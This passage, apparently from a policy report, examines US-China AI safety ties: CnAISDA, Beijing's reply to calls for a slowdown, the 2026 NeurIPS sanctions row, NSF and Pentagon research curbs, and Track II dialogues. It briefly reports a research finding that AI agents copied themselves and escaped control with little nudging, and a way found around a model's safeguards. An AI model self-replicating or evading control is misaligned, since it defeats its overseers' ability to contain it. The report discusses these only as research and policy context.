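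Because CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, the Chinese government did not have to choose among rivals and could decide later who should regulate frontier AI. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing bodies. The arrangement created no new regulator that could hold back Chinese developers while the leadership was relying on AI for economic growth. Some members test models themselves, but CnAISDA was not set up to do so.

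CnAISDA's relationship with the state is deliberately vague. Fu Ying wrote that it was "established with government support". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. At that time CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, but noted that all its members were subject to state supervision.

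CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The English version of a document it shared in Paris proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version also asks for early warnings about such systems, but it does not mention thresholds, which could eventually commit a developer to act.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new Shanghai-based world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That had not happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including embassy officials. The organisers' account of the meeting still describes CnAISDA as "representing China" (Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door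 Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)).

### Official posts and public warnings

The table lists the state-linked posts of four Chinese signatories of IDAIS statements. All four helped build CnAISDA or spoke for it. Most of the details come from Singer and colleagues, and some of those about Zeng's posts come from a conference biography, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025).

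| Signatory | Posts and links to the state | A public warning or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI; received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024 | Said in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated" |
| Xue Lan | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired an advisory body of the science ministry | Co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control |
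| Zeng Yi | Member of a national committee on AI governance; dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; leads the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua | Urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry |

These posts give the scientists access to officials that an outside critic would lack. Xue's committee wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which required AI to remain under human control at all times. But the posts also make it risky to contradict the government in public. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and Singer and colleagues note that universities' research priorities follow national goals.

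Fu's case shows that a signatory can take a global danger seriously and still defend a national interest. In an article about CnAISDA's launch, she argued that open-source systems, in which Chinese companies are especially strong, make problems easier to detect. She was disagreeing with Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic.

### Beijing's reply to the slowdown calls

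Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei and his supporters on 14 September, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). In his published remarks, Guo did not say whether AI development should slow, though many news reports reasonably read them as rejecting a slowdown.

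The journalist's question to Guo also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. The newspaper translated Guo's phrase as "spreading threat narratives" instead of fear-mongering. He may therefore have been objecting to the idea of a Chinese threat at least as much as to warnings about AI itself.

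Guo sounded more cautious the next day, when a journalist asked how China assesses the risks of AI. He said the speed of development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI safety framework, released on the day of his first reply (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). Under the framework, developers should watch for progress that outruns people's ability to control it, according to Mint. Over the two days, China criticised the American warnings but also repeated much of their content.

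Senior executives of Chinese AI companies have generally not called for a slowdown either, Bloomberg reported in September. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, the leading Chinese scientist Gao Wen said that "development is paramount". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "because of one concern or another".

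Gao did accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Both men's rules would cover some of the same systems, although Gao would leave the rest of the industry unrestricted. The panellists also reportedly agreed that companies were already dealing with self-improving AI, which weakens Chan's argument that China regards it as a distant prospect.

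Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and called for compulsory incident reporting.

Xue, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a rule like Gao's, aimed only at systems that exceed their design, could take effect too late, and a regulator would have to act on weaker signs. That is an argument for more caution than Gao wanted, but Xue did not endorse a general slowdown.

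Xue and Zeng, two of CnAISDA's leading figures, had gone further in October 2025, when they supported the statement against building superintelligence. Their government has never proposed such a halt. Their support does not count as defying the ministry, because it came 11 months before the ministry's reply and the statement was about a future kind of system. Gao and Gong have ties to this group, since Tsinghua University's *Academic Committee* lists both as members of a body at Xue's institute, alongside Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Russell.

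### Persuasion or permission?

The order of events gives some support to the idea that scientists persuaded the Chinese state. Chinese experts were discussing catastrophic risks by the late 2010s, well before the leadership discussed them prominently. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's highest decision-making body after its own standing committee, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Xi repeated most of that list in Shanghai in July 2026 and said AI must remain "always under human control", as MIRI records. Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

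The phrase about human control had appeared in the science ministry's 2021 norms, an official document written by a committee that Xue chaired. Xue's role suggests that scientists influenced the wording, but without the drafts, an outsider can't tell whether the phrase came from them or from the government.

On the other reading, scientists say what the state permits, including warnings that are useful to it. Singer and colleagues judge that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. A group of famous scientists who worry about extinction helps China join those discussions, and places no burden on Chinese companies as long as it can't regulate them. An observer at the 2026 Shanghai conference, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), noticed that both officials and academics used careful language on the main stage.

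But the range of permitted views is fairly wide. Yao's remark about elimination was starker than anything in the official documents. He made it at the 2024 Shanghai conference, which was still an almost entirely domestic event, so his warnings were probably not meant only for foreigners. Zeng's support for halting superintelligence is also hard to explain as a message from the government.

Both accounts may be right about different subjects. Officials could have learned from scientists that loss of control is a serious problem, and still discourage them from saying that Chinese companies should slow down. A simpler possibility is that Gao and Gong agree with the government because they believe that China needs the technology and that engineers can make it safe. Many American researchers hold similar views about their own country, and people don't generally assume that their government dictated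 those views.

What the joint statements mean depends on how close each research community is to its own government. If Chinese scientists persuaded their government, the main obstacle to acting on shared fears is in Washington, which is the one-sided form of the usual claim. If they mostly say what Beijing allows, a joint statement is partly an agreement between American scientists and the Chinese state.

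### What would tell the two readings apart

The best evidence would be dated drafts and records of advice. They could show, for instance, why TC260 changed its approach to chemical and biological weapons between 2024 and 2025. If scientists pressed for the change while officials resisted, that would be strong evidence that the scientists persuaded them. Evidence that scientists took up the subject only after officials instructed them to would support the view that they followed the government's lead.

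Researchers' public behaviour can also help show how far they stand from their government, especially when it puts them at risk. The September reply was close to an official line on calls for a slowdown. If Zeng or Xue now tells a Chinese audience, in Chinese, that he still supports a halt, he will show that scientists can depart from that line. Silence is harder to interpret, because a scientist who says nothing may have changed his mind, become more cautious or decided that he can achieve more in private.

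Anonymous surveys could reach people who hold no official post. One established method is the list experiment. Researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus one sensitive statement. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing anyone's answer. A list experiment with a statement such as "China should slow frontier AI even if America does not" could show whether Chinese researchers are closer to Gao or to Zeng. The same survey would also be useful in America, where employees may hesitate to disagree with their company's chief executive.

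Elmgren and colleagues say that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that China's leaders take frontier risks seriously. If the government gave the network money, staff and the authority to test Chinese models before release, it would be making a commitment that foreign diplomacy doesn't require. It could still do so for its own reasons, so we would learn more about the state's commitment than about who persuaded it.

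### The United Nations consultation

A 2026 consultation suggests that governments and other groups have different priorities for AI in much of the world, regardless of relations between Beijing and Washington. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions during the six months of preparation for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

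This is only indirect evidence about China and the United States. The ranking combines governments from many countries, most of which build no frontier models and have good reason to worry about being left out. A government that puts capacity-building first may still rank safety a close second. The other groups in the UN process include companies and civil society as well as academics, so their preference for safety can't be taken as the view of AI scientists. Submissions were also voluntary, and those who care most about safety may have been the most likely to write in.

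The combined ranking probably describes China's government better than America's. China has made help for poorer countries a central theme of its AI diplomacy. In Geneva, the American representative, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty, which match neither of the top choices. The consultation is more useful as a caution against reading "politics" in the usual claim as only the rivalry between the two powers. Governments outside that rivalry also have priorities that differ from those of the people who write to them about AI, so ending it would not necessarily close the gap.

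## How have government rules limited contact between researchers?

Scientists who agree about a danger may still need permission to study it together. In 2026 two American agencies moved to stop researchers they fund from working with dozens of Chinese universities. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, withdrew its support for attending one of the field's leading conferences. None of these measures appears to make an exception for safety research. Scientists may still meet and sign joint statements. Some of the lost contact resulted from organisations doing more than the law required.

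### Five days in March

Tens of thousands of AI researchers gather each year at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS). In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. A rule excluding large Chinese institutions would therefore have changed the conference considerably.

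On 23 March 2026 the San Diego-based NeurIPS Foundation released the handbook for that year's meeting. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the foundation said in the handbook it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The clause named only the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) list. As quoted by Global Times, it also covered anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" a listed party.

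The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which covers much more than that clause, including restrictions that NeurIPS did not have to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The tool's database contains dozens of Chinese organisations, including major telecoms companies and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present work at NeurIPS, would also have been affected, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, first published in WIRED.

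On 25 March the China Computer Federation condemned the rule as politicising academic exchange. It asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work for it, and said it would drop the conference from its recommended list unless the organisers corrected the policy. On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and announced plans to remove NeurIPS from its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics protested the same day.

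Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not referee any NeurIPS papers that year. She had no link to a listed institution and was not a citizen of any sanctioned country. She complained that the rule harmed researchers because of arbitrary decisions by the American government.

On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. According to The Standard, it also stopped counting papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as qualifying work in its own funding programmes, though Chinese academic societies could still judge their scientific merit. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes CAST's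 accusation that the organisers had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) said that the handbook had linked to the wrong tool because the foundation and its lawyers had misunderstood each other, and that nobody had intended to go beyond what the law required. The organisers replaced the link and limited the restriction to the SDN list.

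### How much of the ban was law?

The foundation operates under American law, so it has to comply with US sanctions. It said this obligation covered only the SDN list, which the government uses mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* points out that the other lists in the search tool limit business with the organisations on them but set no rules on academic publishing or conferences. For instance, a ban on selling a company advanced technology does not stop an American professor from refereeing its papers.

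Most of the March ban therefore went beyond what the law required, which is known as over-compliance. Over-compliance usually comes from caution, whereas NeurIPS says it made a mistake, but the effect on an author at Huawei would have been the same in either case.

Even the narrower rule depends partly on how lawyers interpret sanctions. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, so journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers could go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. The reversal concerned authors in embargoed countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for a company or person on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether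 it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

The narrower rule may still exclude some Chinese authors. Global Times says the SDN sanctions list covers 873 Chinese entities, but the list is used mainly against criminals and terrorists, so presumably few of them are machine-learning laboratories. NeurIPS says its corrected policy matches its past practice and that of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), two large professional societies for engineers and computer scientists. If so, American law did not become stricter for Chinese AI researchers in March 2026.

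Version 2026.3 of the *Main Track Handbook* is no clearer. Its one line on institutional eligibility refers readers to "U.S. State Department Guidelines" (NeurIPS, 2026). The line doesn't name a list, and the Treasury, not the State Department, maintains the SDN list. A cautious author at a Chinese company could easily conclude that submitting was not worth the trouble.

### After the apology

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. Weeks later, with the May deadline for papers approaching, a researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was still unsure whether to submit. Another Chinese scientist, who had helped run the review process in earlier years, said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

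CAST's published terms are milder than feared, since they do not forbid anyone to submit a paper or attend. Some Chinese researchers apparently also over-complied, by treating a loss of funding and credit as a political ban. They may have judged correctly what their employers wanted, but the written rule did not require it.

More broadly, this strengthened the case in China for separate institutions. According to the former NeurIPS reviewer, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote that Chinese researchers should not always tie their future to rules made by others. Sixteen societies affiliated with CAST then launched a joint initiative on AI governance. Its founding document opposes "academic barriers" and calls for safe and responsible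 AI, CoinGeek reported.

It is unclear how far Chinese participation in NeurIPS fell. The 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, so Chinese researchers did not withdraw completely. But organisers may have appointed some of them before the dispute, and the presence of a few people on a committee does not show what thousands of authors did.

Comparing the share of accepted NeurIPS papers from Chinese institutions in 2025 and 2026 would be a better test. A steady share would not prove that the boycott failed, because Chinese output has been growing fast. In 2025 corresponding authors based in China accounted for 40 per cent of ACM's 40,000 articles, double the 2020 level. The comparison should therefore include other leading machine-learning conferences in the same year. If China's share rose at those and fell at NeurIPS, the boycott would be the likely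 reason.

### The main restrictions of 2026

NeurIPS corrected its rule within a week. The American restrictions on research funding have lasted longer, and they cover both joint work and where scientists publish it.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who has to comply | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) policy | Using NSF money for research with organisations on US restricted-party lists; holding posts at them or taking their research support | Universities with NSF grants and the senior researchers on those grants | Announced on 8 July; planned start on 1 October |
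| Pentagon's Section 1286 list | Pentagon research funding for organisations that work with listed universities | Universities that want Pentagon money | List expanded on 23 July; audits of 30 universities from August |
| Export directive to Anthropic | Foreign nationals' access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Anthropic | 12 June, for several weeks |
| CAST measures | CAST funding for attending NeurIPS 2026 and credit for its papers | Scholars who depend on CAST funding or evaluations | 27 March |
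| Exit bans | Leaving China | Two executives of the AI company Manus | Reported by 27 March |

### American grants and listed Chinese universities

The NSF is one of the main American funders of basic research. Its letter to the research community, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, bars the use of NSF money for research carried out with a listed organisation or its employees. Senior researchers on a grant may not hold a post at such an organisation or take research support from it while the grant lasts. When applying for a grant, they and their universities must certify that they comply.

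The agency previously assessed such partnerships one at a time, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). It now considers no safeguard sufficient if the partner is on a list. The letter says the restrictions start in fiscal year 2027, and the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* gives the intended date as 1 October 2026. The University of South Alabama told staff in *Research Security* that the agency had begun introducing the restrictions before then.

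The number of Chinese institutions affected depends on the restricted party lists. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists. Congress and several departments created them for different purposes, and they carry different legal restrictions, according to a guide from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A university can be on a list that restricts American exports to it even if no law prohibits writing a paper with its staff. The NSF has made one rule covering all 12 lists for the projects it funds.

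The NSF's ban on joint research with listed Chinese institutions applies only to work that the NSF pays for. A professor with an NSF grant may still work with a listed university on a separately funded project, provided she takes no post or research support there. In mid-July, several of China's best universities were not on the lists under their own names; an article on iFeng found no such entry for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang. *Science* magazine's report, excerpted in Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, overstated the rule by describing a ban on collaboration between every scientist the NSF funds and nearly all Chinese research institutions.

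Nine days later the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its Section 1286 list, one of the lists in the NSF's letter. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that the expanded list has 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese. The Pentagon said it wanted to curb unauthorised technology transfers to "foreign countries of concern".

Reuters describes the Pentagon's funding ban as broader than the NSF's. The ban stops the Pentagon from funding research at any organisation that works with a listed Chinese university, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*. If officials apply that literally, a whole university could lose its Pentagon grants because of one department's partnership.

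In August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their foreign research ties or risk losing federal money. The audits led to more than 80 actions to end or wind down partnerships, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). Virginia Tech brought forward the closure of its undergraduate programme with Xidian University, which had already stopped admitting students but was due to continue until 2029 for those enrolled. The university also had to explain recent joint papers with Shandong University, which the Pentagon had listed in July. It said active collaboration had ended in 2019 and the papers came from earlier work.

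The next additions to the list could matter much more for AI safety. In October John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Pentagon to add 62 laboratories and 58 more Chinese universities, including Tsinghua, where Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang all work. Russell sits on a committee at Tsinghua. If the Pentagon listed the university, an American who sat on a committee there and was also a senior researcher on an NSF grant might have to leave the committee, depending on whether the NSF counted membership as a "position".

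Moolenaar also wants to extend the ban to other federal funders. In May he introduced the House version of the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026). The Senate version would forbid using any federal research award to collaborate with an organisation on a restricted list. Neither version had become law.

### Why universities go further than the rules

Universities have strong reasons to stop more projects than the rules forbid. A university that wrongly certifies its compliance may face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtained it dishonestly. The law firm Steptoe warned grant recipients about this in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*. Stopping a harmless project hurts the university much less, and mostly hurts the researchers.

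A computer science professor at a leading American public university is careful in his dealings with Chinese colleagues because he fears unwanted scrutiny, even though his research is in the public domain. He told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Ren Mengye of New York University, who was the NeurIPS communications chair in 2025, said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

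That caution is older than the 2026 rules. American scientists also blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative. The first Trump administration started the initiative to combat economic espionage, but it ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney found that joint Chinese and American work on AI peaked in 2019, so the NSF letter cannot have started the decline.

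The public university professor also said his department now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Restrictions and fear of investigation could explain this, but so could better opportunities for young researchers in China. Either way, fewer Chinese students at American universities will mean fewer of the personal ties that later cooperation often depends on.

### Foreign nationals and Anthropic's models

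On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

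CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying at once. It restricted more people than the directive covered, but unlike NeurIPS, it had not misread the law and was trying to meet a broad legal demand at short notice.

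Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed the method and found that the technique revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could be found with other public models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government's evidence is not public. But the scientists who signed the London statement share the government's goal of preventing AI from helping hackers.

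The directive could also have obstructed safety research. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic described it, the directive would have barred British testers as well as Chinese ones. It would also have applied to a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley and to a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If such orders became common, two members of the same American laboratory could have different access to the system they were studying, depending on their nationality.

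### Limits on the Chinese side

China's restrictions on researchers are harder to count than America's. The NSF published its letter and the Pentagon published its list, but news of China's exit bans came from press reports. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, the authorities had reportedly barred two executives of Manus, a Chinese-founded company, from leaving China while regulators reviewed whether Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company had broken investment rules. Beijing later blocked the deal.

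The two men were company executives in a dispute over a sale, not scientists trying to attend a safety meeting, and Beijing could argue that it needed them available for a regulatory review. Even so, other Chinese AI founders may now be more cautious about foreign partnerships and travel, and such founders are among the people organisers of safety dialogues want to invite.

CAST's measures affect researchers more directly. They began as a protest against unequal treatment, which was reasonable while NeurIPS appeared to be excluding large parts of Chinese industry but less so once the organisers narrowed the rule. By continuing to withhold funding and credit, CAST itself discouraged the open exchange it accused the Americans of damaging.

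### Is safety research exempt anywhere?

The NSF's prohibitions depend on who the partner is, regardless of the research subject. CAST's measures apply to every NeurIPS paper, and the directive to Anthropic, as the company described it, applied to every foreign national. The same rules therefore apply to a study of how to stop AI systems from copying themselves and a study of faster image recognition.

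On a WIRED podcast, the journalist Will Knight described a Chinese cybersecurity researcher he met in 2026 who had built a test of AI models' hacking abilities. The researcher said that restrictions prevented Americans from collaborating with him. He also wanted American companies to take part in the test, but they were unsure how to do so.

Knight did not name the researcher's institution or the rule at issue. The Americans might have faced a clear legal ban or been avoiding a risk that nobody had properly assessed. The companies' uncertainty suggests that over-compliance was at least part of the problem, since a company that cannot tell whether a joint test is legal will probably not run it.

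The other scientist is a professor at Fudan whose laboratory studies whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers, find resources and escape control. Knight said that the models did so with "a little bit of nudging", and that the professor was keen to study the danger with American researchers. Self-replication is the first of the Beijing red lines. But Fudan has been on the Pentagon's list since July, so an American university that joined the project could put its Pentagon funding at risk.

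American officials have serious reasons to be strict. Several listed institutions belong to the Chinese military, and two universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, have been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2001. Knowledge of how an AI agent breaks into a network can help attackers as well as defenders, and developers can learn what to train for from a test of hacking skill. Knight also noted that the two countries have long hacked each other, which makes cybersecurity one of the hardest subjects to build trust on. The NSF has concluded that precautions within a project cannot remove such risks.

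China's Commerce Ministry replied that the United States was forcing its own universities to take sides and would weaken its own science, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM slams US curbs on research ties with China, vows necessary countermeasures*. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, speaking about the whole field, similarly said that separate national communities would be a "massive loss". Neither was talking specifically about safety. But an escaped AI agent could spread across borders, so both countries lose something if researchers studying that risk cannot compare tests.

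The security argument for limiting contact is much stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. A shared set of hacking exercises could strengthen a rival's cyber forces, whereas a common definition of an AI incident would reveal very little. Rules based on lists of institutions apply regardless of the kind of work. They stop an American from using an NSF grant to write that definition with a listed university, but not from developing hacking exercises with an unlisted one.

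The remaining contact mostly falls outside federally funded research. Scientists from both countries still signed the London statement in April 2026, and in May people from Huawei, which is under American sanctions, contributed to the revised Singapore Consensus alongside American academics. Researchers can read one another's published papers, but it is harder for them to run the same experiments and examine the results together, as Knight's two scientists wanted.

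An exemption for safety research would allow more of this contact, but someone would have to decide which research counts as safety. The test of hacking abilities would probably be the hardest case, since it may be meant for defense but contain material useful to attackers. Officials would need to review each project's partner, data and planned use, much as the NSF did under the case-by-case system it is now abandoning.

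## Has agreement among scientists changed what the governments do?

Chinese and American experts had already recommended several of the things their governments agreed on between 2024 and 2026, including human control of nuclear weapons and an emergency channel for AI incidents. But officials had other reasons to adopt these ideas, so the experts' influence is hard to prove. A new American model, Anthropic's Mythos, did more to revive official talks in 2026 than any meeting of scientists did.

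The table applies three tests to five cases to help separate the experts' influence from coincidence. The tests are whether officials used the experts' wording, whether the experts spoke first, and whether something else would have led to the same decision.

| Possible influence | Shared wording | Timing | Other explanation | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on the Geneva talks of May 2024 | Little | Fits | Biden and Xi wanted to steady relations | Weak |
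| The same dialogue on the nuclear agreement of November 2024 | Close | Fits | It was already American policy | Moderate |
| The dialogue's 2026 report on that year's official agreements | Partial | Fits | Alarm over Mythos; existing hotlines as a model | Weak to moderate |
| Beijing IDAIS meeting on Chinese safety policy | Partial | Some official wording is older | The same scientists already advised the state | Weak |
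| American experts' visit of April 2026 on the May summit | Almost none | AI was already on the agenda | Alarm over Mythos | Very weak |

Many of the people involved are policy scholars and former officials rather than computer scientists, so even a clear success would be weak evidence that AI researchers can change policy.

### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

Fu Ying and the retired American officer John Allen started the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in 2019. One of its two funders was the Berggruen Institute, which later hosted the Venice IDAIS meeting. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept meeting twice a year even when relations between the countries were at their worst. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

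Most early discussions were about weapons. The experts examined how an AI-enabled weapon identifies its target, whether it can comply with international law and how secure it is. Because there were few real cases of military AI to study, they worked through invented scenarios, such as autonomous systems in the deep ocean or a large AI model that advises commanders in battle.

They also worked on a glossary, though accounts of it differ. Xiao and Zhu report "consensus on 25 terms". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that, for the first six terms, the teams compared definitions that each country's agencies had published and did not try to write shared ones. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. It is useful to know what the other side means by an autonomous weapon, but that is not the same as agreeing on a definition.

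Xiao and Zhu write that both think tanks in the dialogue invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Officials could therefore learn what the experts thought, but that doesn't show what they did with it. David Edelman of MIT, a former official who takes part in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results of such meetings. This makes it easier for officials to listen, but they never have to credit the experts with an idea.

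Tech Policy Press claims that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the 2024 Geneva talks, which it describes as focused on military AI. Shortly before the talks, Brookings made the smaller claim that the teams had worked discreetly partly to "help lay a path" for officials. The talks do not look well prepared. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who also takes part in the dialogue, later called them "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

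The Geneva talks also had a different subject. Xiao and Zhu had predicted that officials would find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI, and the American experts did go to Geneva to discuss the risks of advanced systems. Five years of discussion about weapons may have shown the governments that talks were possible, but it had not prepared them to discuss those risks. Biden and Xi also had a diplomatic reason to announce talks. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) describes their November 2023 meeting as an attempt to restabilise relations after a troubled year.

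The dialogue is more likely to have influenced the nuclear agreement. By April 2024 the two teams shared an understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed nearly the same rule seven months later. Washington did not need the dialogue to reach this position, since the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop". Getting Beijing to say it jointly with the Americans was harder, and Tsinghua's reports to its government may have helped. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official Geneva talks with producing the agreement. Without the Chinese government's internal papers, outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogue or the Geneva talks mattered more.

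### The 2026 report on non-state actors

Before the May 2026 summit, members of both teams published a set of essays, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. In the main essay, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries:

- agree on common safety guidelines, including limits on what models will do for users who want help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons
- exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, such as their prompts and patterns of behaviour
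- set up emergency hotlines, so that a country under attack can check whether the attack really came from the other

Chan argues that without common guidelines, attackers could practise "safety arbitrage" by choosing whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions.

The Chinese authors agreed that the danger was real but attached conditions to cooperation. Qi Haotian wanted it to begin with small, well-defined steps and to avoid holding back development, particularly in poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng doubted that the two countries could solve the problem alone, and wanted them to take any agreement to the United Nations. In a separate interview, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), Chan wanted the United States to keep China from defining the terms of AI governance by itself. The experts agreed on the threat but stressed different things about global rules, much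 as their governments did in September.

Officials later used some of the same language. Before the summit, US Treasury officials said that the presidents would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors". The incident channel agreed in September also resembles Chan's hotline. But Bessent and Chan proposed different remedies for the same threat. Bessent wanted his May protocol to stop non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Chan assumed that anyone with a few hundred dollars could already use a frontier model, and wanted to limit what such models would do for attackers.

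The governments could also have thought of a hotline without a think tank. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, before the summit, a senior administration official compared the planned AI channel to others that the United States already had in many areas. Other expert groups were also making suggestions. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records a Track II meeting in Beijing in October 2025 that discussed AI and proposals for more contact between the governments. Bessent gave his November 2026 speech on the AI dialogue to the same committee. With so many overlapping groups, crediting any one of them is mostly guesswork.

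### Officials at the Beijing scientists' meeting

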